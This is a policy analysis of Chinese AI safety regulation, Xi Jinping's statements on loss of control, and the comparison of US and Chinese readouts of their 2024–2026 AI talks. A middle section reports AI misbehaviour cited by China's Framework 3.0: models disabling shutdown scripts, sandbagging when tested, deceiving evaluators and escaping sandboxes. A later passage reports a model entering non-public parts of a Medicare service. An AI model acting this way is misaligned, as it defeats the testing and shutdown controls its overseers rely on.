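Strict enforcement of content rules is stronger evidence that Beijing is able to restrain a dangerous but politically harmless model than that it is willing to. The regulator already knows who the developers are, requires them to file before launch and can suspend their services.

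### State and military projects

All these rules are addressed to companies and institutions, but a rival government may worry more about what the Chinese state is building for itself. The 2023 measures don't apply to organizations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public, and a military laboratory has no reason to offer its systems to the public. Similarly, someone who studied only the rules for Soviet drug companies in 1980 would have learned nothing about Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.

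According to the Global Times, the export draft would ban the export of AI agents that serve national defense, core government work and key information infrastructure. Ministries don't usually write rules for things they never expect to exist, so the clause is a small clue that officials expect Chinese developers to supply agents for defense. The ban would keep those agents from foreign users but would not limit how the Chinese military uses them.

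The company rules are still relevant despite this objection. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies build China's leading models, and an agreement on how developers train, test or release such models would have to work through regulators like these. A state customer may also adapt a company's model. But an analyst should state which projects each finding covers, and report separately that the rules leave military work almost entirely unexamined.

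The same exemption in the 2023 measures covers a very capable model that a company builds and uses only inside its own laboratory, perhaps to help design the next one, because the company isn't offering a service to the public. That model might be the most dangerous one the company has. A Chinese rule that required outside testing before a model was used internally would be hard to explain as censorship, since the public wouldn't be reading its answers.

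## What Chinese statements on loss of control show

No Chinese rule yet requires a company to show that people could still shut down its most capable model. But Chinese officials have begun to write in detail about the danger of losing control of AI, and Xi Jinping raised it himself at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

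### From the Central Committee down

The most detailed Chinese text on loss of control, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), ranks lowest in authority. TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee and works under the guidance of the internet regulator. The table lists the main sources from most to least authoritative.

| Source | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee resolution | July 2024 | Promises oversight of AI safety in one clause that doesn't mention loss of control |
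| Xi in Shanghai | July 2026 | AI "always under human control"; measures "to forestall loss of control" |
| Premier Li Qiang in Shanghai | July 2025 | Calls for a global governance framework |
| Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos | January 2025 | Warns of "reckless competition among countries" |
| TC260's framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Long lists of risks and remedies |

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Ding said that unchecked competition would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI quotes him as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The quotation is the best in its memo because Ding named the race itself as the problem. But Washington was restricting chip sales to China at the time, and a government that only wanted to catch up would also have asked its rivals to stop racing.

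The sentence MIRI takes from Li is about forming a global framework with broad consensus. Xi used nearly the same words a year later, and TC260 copied Xi's version into Framework 3.0. All three statements repeat one approved line, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

In the original Chinese of *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more precisely regulators must judge how far to go, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control (防范失控). He takes the speed for granted and wants safeguards to keep up with it, and he doesn't suggest slowing down.

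The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), also makes him sound more cautious than he was. He said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The English version says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight given to development.

In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed a "stop button". Xi also used a horse metaphor, but he described a fine steed that should run both fast and steadily.

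In his speech, Xi gave numbers only for promises about development. He offered poorer countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would bring a weather-warning system to 30 countries. He gave no number, agency or deadline for preventing loss of control, so nobody could later show that officials had missed a target.

Xi has also raised the subject with his own officials. Arcesati writes that Xi warned about loss of control at a January 2026 Politburo study session on future technologies in general. In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. Outsiders see only summaries of Politburo sessions, but these domestic mentions make it less likely that the speech was meant only for foreigners.

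It is less clear what Xi meant. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control (失控) in Chinese writing on AI. It gives the word two senses: a machine stops working according to its rules or to human wishes, or people lose the ability to direct it. The first sense is broad enough that it could include a warehouse robot dropping a crate. TC260 added another use in Framework 2.0, whose English text mentions "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might acquire them. A program that counted the word 失控 would not distinguish between these meanings.

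### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has published a version of the framework every September since 2024. The first was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English text from a European standards office. It already included a short item on AI becoming uncontrollable in the future by acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from people. This item appears near the end of the list, with the ethical risks.

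In 2025 the drafters divided the risks into finer categories and added principles for grading them, which SESEC considers the main changes. They also added an appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that its first principle was human control, with people keeping "the final decision-making authority". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that this version had made existential risks a policy consideration. Sheehan and Singer mention neither deception by models nor self-improvement in their account of the nearly thirty risks, which suggests that both were at most minor themes.

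Recursive self-improvement and loss of control are both prominent in version 3.0. In the preface, the drafters write that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and improve themselves recursively. They add that whether AI's speed and direction of development will exceed human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance", in the official English version quoted by MIRI.

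TC260 writes that models may break rules to complete a task. They may take system privileges without permission, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. A box describes reported cases in which some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

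TC260's drafters describe this misbehavior as a flaw in the models themselves and list it alongside hallucination (inventing false statements). They say models fail to absorb safety rules because of insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐) in training. In July, Arcesati had found it unclear whether China's leaders were concerned about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. The drafters clearly are, but that doesn't show what Xi thinks. The drafters treat misbehavior as already happening, and say that AI "may even" escape human control altogether.

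The cases in the box come from what the drafters call industry reports. They are useful evidence that the drafters read such reports and took them seriously, but not that Chinese laboratories have caught their own models doing these things. Much of the rest of version 3.0 is borrowed from senior leaders. Its principle on preventing loss of control repeats Xi's Shanghai sentence on human control word for word, and its preface opens with another of his sentences. The new information is in the passages on self-improvement and deception, which have no counterpart in his speech.

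Ideas may also have passed from the technical committee TC260 up to the leadership. In Shanghai, Xi spoke of AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). TC260 sorts its list of risks under three headings, including these two, and a legal scholar interviewed on state television said the committee had extended its attention to secondary risks in 2025. But Chinese cybersecurity specialists had used similar terms before that, so Xi's speechwriters may have found them elsewhere.

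### What the framework obliges anyone to do

The document has no legal force. Wen Yuheng, a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that it was guidance, but that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that needs the internet regulator's permission to launch its products will probably not ignore the document. But if it did, the regulator would need some other rule to punish the company.

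Foreign readers could easily overestimate the official authority of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says "the Chinese government" issued it, while Xinhua's domestic announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names TC260 as the issuer and says research bodies and companies helped draft it.

Officials expect three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports this from an official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's technical support center says China urgently needs to fill gaps in routine professional testing. He mentions poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Officials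 often describe gaps when they want a bigger budget, but Wang is on the regulator's own technical staff and is telling a domestic audience that the second and third layers aren't ready.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers a bureaucratic explanation for the yearly updates. The internet regulator was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and the framework lets it stay influential without them. A regulator with that motive would add the risks people had discussed most since the last edition. In 2026 those would have included deception and self-improvement, whether or not anyone in the leadership was worried about them. The longer list of risks is therefore good evidence of what Chinese specialists know about, but weaker evidence of what their superiors fear.

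### The same passages, read three ways

Sheehan and Singer see growing concern in China about extreme risks, and MIRI sees a desire there to coordinate with other countries. The China Media Project disputes that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging, a view it attributes to Sheehan and Singer, among others. It argues that China's first priority is "control for political ends".

The three analyses draw on different texts. Sheehan and Singer based their article on Framework 2.0, the China Media Project used a standard for generative AI and a pledge by Chinese companies, and MIRI relied mainly on speeches. The first two analyses were published before Framework 3.0 and the Shanghai speech appeared, so they could not have used either.

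| Passage | Literal meaning | Growing concern | Wish to coordinate | Political security first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 (Xi) | The more promptly measures against loss of control must improve | Supports | Neutral | Could fit |
| 主动欺骗评测人员、隐藏真实能力、拒绝用户指令 (TC260) | Actively deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities, refusing users' instructions | Supports strongly | Neutral | Counts against |
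| 绕过安全护栏输出违法信息 (TC260) | Getting past safety guardrails to put out illegal information | Neutral | Neutral | Supports |
| 反对在人工智能领域泛化国家安全概念 (Xi) | Oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI | Neutral | Sets a condition | Neutral |
| 以促进人工智能创新发展为第一要务 (TC260) | Promoting AI innovation and development is the first task | Limits it | Limits it | Neutral |

The second passage, which lists refusal as a danger, is the hardest for the China Media Project to explain. A censor worries about a chatbot that follows users' instructions too readily, and wants it to refuse when a user asks about Taiwanese independence. Only someone worried about people losing control of the machine would consider refusal dangerous.

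The third passage fits the China Media Project's view. The drafters write that when attackers trick a model past its guardrails, the result is illegal information, which in China includes banned political speech. A Western engineer would more likely have mentioned bomb-making instructions.

Xi's own sentence could be read in several ways. Arcesati notes that "controllable" has been used to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal ran an essay that, in her reading, expanded the idea of human control to include preserving people's judgment and power in the AI age. That concern is broader and vaguer than the concern that a model might disable its shutdown script.

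MIRI's case depends partly on how it quotes Xi. The memo puts his call for a global framework next to his call for human control, though the two come from different parts of the speech. It also leaves out his next sentence, in which he urged countries to oppose the overuse of national security in AI and the placing of one country's security above that of others. He was almost certainly thinking of American export controls. TC260 also explicitly lists the export controls of "individual countries" as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. China's idea of cooperating on *anquan* therefore includes regaining access to chips.

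In its memo, MIRI claims only that China wants to coordinate, and the texts support this. The forms of coordination Xi named include the United Nations, common technical standards, training for developing countries and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. None of them requires China to stop training a model, so the memo's quotations don't show that Beijing would accept a pause.

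Sheehan and Singer's account fits the evidence best, partly because they claimed less. They never denied that content control and growth came first. If concern among specialists was growing in 2025, the 2026 edition should have had more on extreme risks, and it did. They and the China Media Project still differ on whether such passages will ever place a burden on Chinese companies. The standard that the China Media Project examined requires companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. Until there are equally specific requirements for models that resist shutdown, the China Media Project's account of Chinese priorities better describes what companies have to do.

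### An institute without a laboratory

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety and more accurately describes the body as a network.

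Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the China AI Safety and Development Association combines existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its phone number and address are both at Tsinghua. Its prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. But these people already had posts elsewhere, and the member institutions keep their own work.

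CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues saw no sign that it was set up to test advanced models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear. CnAISDA is therefore weak as a costly signal. A government might have founded such a network because it planned to restrict its developers, or only because it wanted to join other countries' meetings. Singer and colleagues think the wish to participate probably explains most of Beijing's backing. That explanation would be much less plausible if Beijing had hired a few hundred engineers to test unreleased models.

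CnAISDA may matter more through the people it promotes. In June 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Framework 3.0 included deception fifteen months later. He may have influenced the drafters, but they could also have learned about deception from the reports they cite. Xinhua's announcement names two bodies close to the internet regulator among the framework's drafters and doesn't mention CnAISDA.

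Singer and colleagues proposed testing its influence at home by whether top leaders at the July 2025 conference in Shanghai would engage with the risks of advanced AI and then make concrete commitments. Xi himself took up the subject in 2026, which is favorable evidence on the first part, though a year late, but the commitments haven't followed.

### Words beside conduct

We might expect leaders who feared losing control of AI to spend money on the problem, hold back risky models and test the rest. The one sum Xi gave in Shanghai was the size of China's core AI industries, more than a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion), which he presented as an achievement. He gave no figure for safety research. The government's "AI Plus" plan is meant to bring AI into as much of the economy and public administration as possible. A large AI industry doesn't prove indifference to risk, in China or the United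 States, but officials who have to meet adoption targets will have less time for risks that have no targets.

The open release of models is harder to reconcile with China's statements on loss of control. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. Xi nevertheless encouraged open source in his first point, before he addressed risk. Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Xi sees a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

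There is also a safety argument for open models, since outsiders can inspect them, and TC260 complains that the safeguards of closed models are difficult to audit. Version 3.0 also lists prohibited ways of downloading and using open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But neither inspection nor prohibitions help after someone has copied a model that resists shutdown. If Beijing delayed a popular open release for that reason, it would reveal more about its intentions on loss of control than anything it has done so far.

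Companies' testing shows the same imbalance between political content and other dangers. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed an AI safety pledge that included testing their models. Scott Singer saw "strong similarity" between the pledge and thinking abroad about preventing catastrophic risks. The China Media Project found that ten of the seventeen had helped write the standard with the 2,000 questions. It then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs on Uyghur culture. Two named no program and gave a stock answer about the government's good work. The third named some programs but also praised official policy. Asking three models one question is a tiny experiment, but it shows training that worked as the censors intended.

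Evidence of testing for other dangers is thinner. Singer and colleagues report that some members of CnAISDA have checked whether models would help users make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Lu calls China's requirements for the underlying models modest. After Xi's speech, Schaefer expected more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. The October export draft included registration but no safety test, so it is still unclear whether her forecast about testing, the more important part, will prove correct.

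When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). An industry analyst quoted in *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Refusals usually deserve more weight than praise for safety as evidence of intentions, but here Beijing was responding to an American company that wanted to keep ahead of China, and it might respond differently to a government offering equal limits.

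Chinese warnings about loss of control are compatible with the country's continued AI development if its leaders think the danger is real but manageable. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Someone with that view would talk about emergency response and circuit breakers, continue development and regard a pause as unnecessary. The view may be mistaken, but it explains the texts better than the idea that leaders are secretly alarmed or only pretending to worry.

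### Answers to the four questions

The probabilities here are judgments, and a reader who would change one can see what it rests on.

There is about a 75 percent chance that China's leadership believes AI could slip out of human control and that the state should prepare for it. Xi has raised the subject with Chinese officials as well as foreigners, and specialists under his government's regulator have described it in technical detail. There is perhaps only a 15 percent chance that he considers human extinction a pressing danger, since no official text comes close to saying so.

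Beijing already restricts its own developers over political content. If a politically harmless Chinese model caused a visible disaster, Beijing would very likely stop it (around 85 percent), because it has the power to suspend services and cares about public order. The chance that it would stop a model over a test result, before anyone was hurt, seems to be about 35 percent. Confidence in that estimate is low. Officials call innovation their first task, and there is no known case of their giving up a profitable model over a test result.

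There is perhaps a 60 percent chance that China would sign a narrow binding agreement in the next few years on reporting incidents or keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists, provided that it looks like an agreement between equals. The chance is below 5 percent for a treaty that froze the American lead. The texts contain almost nothing about an equal limit on training that came with access to chips, so any estimate for that would depend on the reader's prior beliefs.

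China's record on earlier agreements is the basis for estimating whether it would keep a new one, and its statements on loss of control give no reason to change that estimate. Framework 3.0 does, however, raise the possibility of an unintended violation. If models can recognize a test and hide what they can do, a government that fully intended to comply could break a limit on dangerous abilities without knowing it.

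## Comparing American and Chinese accounts of the same AI talks

Beijing writes its laws, plans and frameworks alone, but both governments publish readouts after their presidents meet, and an analyst can compare them. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but China's readout doesn't mention such an agreement.

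### How to compare two readouts

An analyst starts with both texts in their original languages and notes whose words each sentence reports. In Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, some paragraphs report what Xi said, one reports what Trump said and one reports what "both sides" (双方) agreed. The sentence on AI is in Xi's part. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The only agreement Xinhua reports is to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the new official name for the relationship. So by Beijing's own account, Xi made a proposal about AI that Trump did not formally accept.

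The analyst then sorts the items into those in both readouts, those in both but worded differently, and those in only one. An item in both is good evidence that officials agreed on it, because each government has given the other a text to quote back, but weaker evidence that they understand it the same way. When an item is in only one readout, the other government may have rejected it, found it embarrassing at home, or thought it too minor to print.

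Knowing what each government usually leaves out helps in comparing their accounts. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump talked to reporters in Shenzhen about keeping energy flowing through the Strait of Hormuz and stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Xinhua's readout mentions neither and has only a line about "international and regional issues". So when a Chinese readout omits a topic, that is poor evidence that nobody raised it. The absence of an agreement is more informative, since governments usually like to advertise agreements.

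After that, the analyst has to wait and see what the two governments do.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement in almost the same words. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries have reached.

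Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a non-binding, US-backed document on military AI that contained a similar principle. Beijing may have preferred to make the commitment to Washington alone, or objected to other parts of the document. Either way, an analyst who took the refusal in Seoul as China's final position would soon have been wrong.

Neither side gave up much by agreeing to the sentence. American policy already required a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. A government with no plan to restrain its AI developers would have agreed as readily as one that had such a plan, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on that question. It also doesn't settle difficult cases, such as a president who has a few minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system.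 He controls the decision, but he relies on the system to know whether an attack is happening.

Outsiders can't check whether either government is keeping the promise, but they could see what came of the talks that preceded it. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington saw the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

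The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US president in January 2025. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. The matching sentences in the Lima readouts were good evidence of what the two presidents accepted that day, but readers could not have inferred from them that the talks were about to lapse.

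### One channel, two names

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this when asked, four days after the visit ended. According to Quartz (2026), Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months.

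One of Quartz's sources said China wanted technical talks, not political ones, but two political leaders, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Bessent, led the September meeting, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman described the meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Beijing may want to bargain over AI together with tariffs and chips. Or Washington may simply have put Bessent in charge, and He Lifeng led for China because he was already Bessent's counterpart on trade.

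The presidents met again in Washington a few days later, and each government then announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The American announcement is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both announcements.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
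|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages match almost clause for clause, so officials had probably agreed on one text before each side inserted its own term. The two statements differ more elsewhere. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes the American text as listing gains, such as Chinese purchases of at least 10 million metric tons of coal, and the Chinese text as a single page with few details.

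The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence." The White House said that Trump and Xi had both agreed to use the term, CBS News reported. The Chinese government still used "AI," as did the Xinhua news flash *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's November readout used the Chinese for "super intelligence" (超级智能) only when reporting Trump's words, in a list of areas for cooperation that also included farm goods and energy. Xi may simply not have objected when Trump used the term. But the White House had announced an agreement between the leaders that Chinese officials did not follow even in their first account of the summit. This is a reason for caution when another American official reports what Xi has agreed to.

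The name could affect what the channel covers. Specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with a weaker model could argue that it wasn't an "SI incident". OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither government has published anything that shows whether it would have to report such a case.

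Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what should happen after one. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A report from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy contains the same warning about cyber incidents. Both governments have an interest in avoiding that mistake, which makes their support for the channel easier to believe than most of what they tell each other about AI.

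The September arrangement may still not last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren drew on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries discuss safety at sea. They concluded that such talks can continue if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The arrangement is fairly narrow and both governments seem to want it, but they did not announce a schedule beyond the November exchange.

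### What did Xi agree to in Shenzhen?

On November 10, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reported. China's summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject, and Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen doesn't mention testing or the incident channel.

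After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The same day, he rejected global rules that could "stifle" the technology but accepted that it had harmful elements needing careful management. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

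Bessent made his larger claim on television on November 20. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the other two might not. All three are also looser than the Lima sentence in one respect, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

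Several details give reason to doubt that Xi made a specific commitment. The meeting lasted about an hour, including interpretation, and covered many other subjects. None of the four Chinese officials Xinhua lists as attending holds a military post. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war "must never be fought", which would have been a natural place for a sentence on AI and weapons. Neither Reuters nor *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) mentions such a sentence in describing the declaration, although Russia might have objected to including one.

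An analyst can estimate how much Beijing's silence should weaken an American claim. Suppose that, after hearing Bessent's claim, the analyst sees a 70 percent chance that Xi made a specific commitment on military AI, because Treasury Secretaries seldom invent agreements. If Xi did make one, the chance that Xinhua left it out might be 40 percent. Chinese readouts omit a lot, but Beijing published the Lima sentence and Xi likes to talk about human control. If Xi made no commitment, the chance of silence is about 95 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.42, which lowers the estimate to about 50 percent. An analyst who remembered the White House's claim about "super intelligence" might have started below 70 percent.

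The most likely explanation is that Xi made his usual appeal for human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent applied the exchange to weapons. A Chinese spokesman could settle much of this by confirming the agreement when a reporter asks. By November 28, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

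| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Both leaders affirmed it | The same | Outsiders can't check it |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, for "SI" | Agreed, for "AI" | No published threshold or staffing |
| Next exchange | By November | In November | No public report of a separate meeting |
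| Sharing of testing methods | Bessent expects it | Not mentioned | No public sign of it |
| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent reports an agreement | Not mentioned | No explanation from either side |

The missing exchange is the clearest test in the table, because both governments had scheduled it for November. As of November 17, they had not announced a day. Either government could now argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted, since neither text defines an "exchange". Officials may also have met without announcing it. But if no separate meeting took place, both governments missed the first deadline they set for the new dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

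### Washington as Beijing might read it

An analyst in Beijing who wants to know whether Washington would restrain its AI companies has many documents to read. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. China's commerce ministry used the same figure in its draft export controls three years later. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

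The duty had lasted less than 15 months. A careful Chinese reader might well conclude from this that anything that depended on a president's signature could end at the next inauguration, but would not conclude that Americans had stopped worrying about AI. The Geneva talks had lapsed in the same transition.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 can be read in two opposite ways, much like the Chinese texts that MIRI and the China Media Project interpret so differently. It treats AI as a race that America has to win, and calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also directs federal agencies to test leading models for national security risks and to support research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. A Chinese reader will notice the race and the measures against China, while an American safety researcher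 will notice the testing and research. The plan's proposals, like those in a Chinese plan, were instructions to agencies and did not oblige any company to stop training a model.

On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers. This is good evidence that Washington would not trade chips for safety promises. It is much weaker evidence about whether Washington would share warnings about accidents, since a government could sincerely want both to exchange warnings and to stay ahead in AI. Bessent took roughly that position on November 20, when he defended the military agreement and also said American laboratories had to stay ahead.

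The timing is harder to interpret. Beijing could see tighter rules before a summit as a deliberate insult. But Washington was also in an uproar over spying allegations involving Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Although China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless, the pressure might have led American officials to tighten the rules that week even if no summit had been planned.

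Bills in Congress are even easier to misread. In September 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Within three weeks another Republican, Josh Hawley, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced one that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in federal testing. Each bill is evidence only of what its sponsors want, and most bills never become law, so a Chinese analyst would be wrong to quote either as proof of what America intends.

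### Chinese readings of American motives

Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference in July. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks.

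The prediction came true within two months. It was easy to make, because Washington has repeatedly tightened chip controls since 2022, although it also lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chip under license. The explanation of America's motive is much weaker, because a government might ask for talks if it feared losing the AI race, if it feared an accident, or if its president wanted something to announce.

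University specialists were more hopeful. In an article published ten days after Trump's May visit, Fudan University (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the summit had put the subject on a more pragmatic footing. In another article, *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), the university asked whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. By December they had made little progress towards this, because nearly everything they had agreed on was procedural. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable (Associated Press, via ABC News).

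Like Wang, the scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan were addressing English-language readers, and some of them work professionally on cooperation with America. The state media's version suits a domestic audience that likes hearing that China is winning. Neither the scholars nor the state media speak for the leadership, so their disagreement shows mainly that Beijing's official line allows both views.

Some readers in each country assume the worst about the same text, and their accusations can contradict each other. When Dario Amodei and others called in September for limits on advanced AI, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state media treated the warnings as an attempt to help America.

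### More text, more contradictions

A Chinese analyst can read American hearings, court filings, budgets and draft bills that have no public equivalent in Beijing. These records are more useful for learning what the United States can do than for predicting what it will do, because the people speaking in them disagree and nobody requires them to take a common position.

In September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). But the White House's own fact sheet announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". In November, Bessent had to play down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions, after voicing those differences himself.

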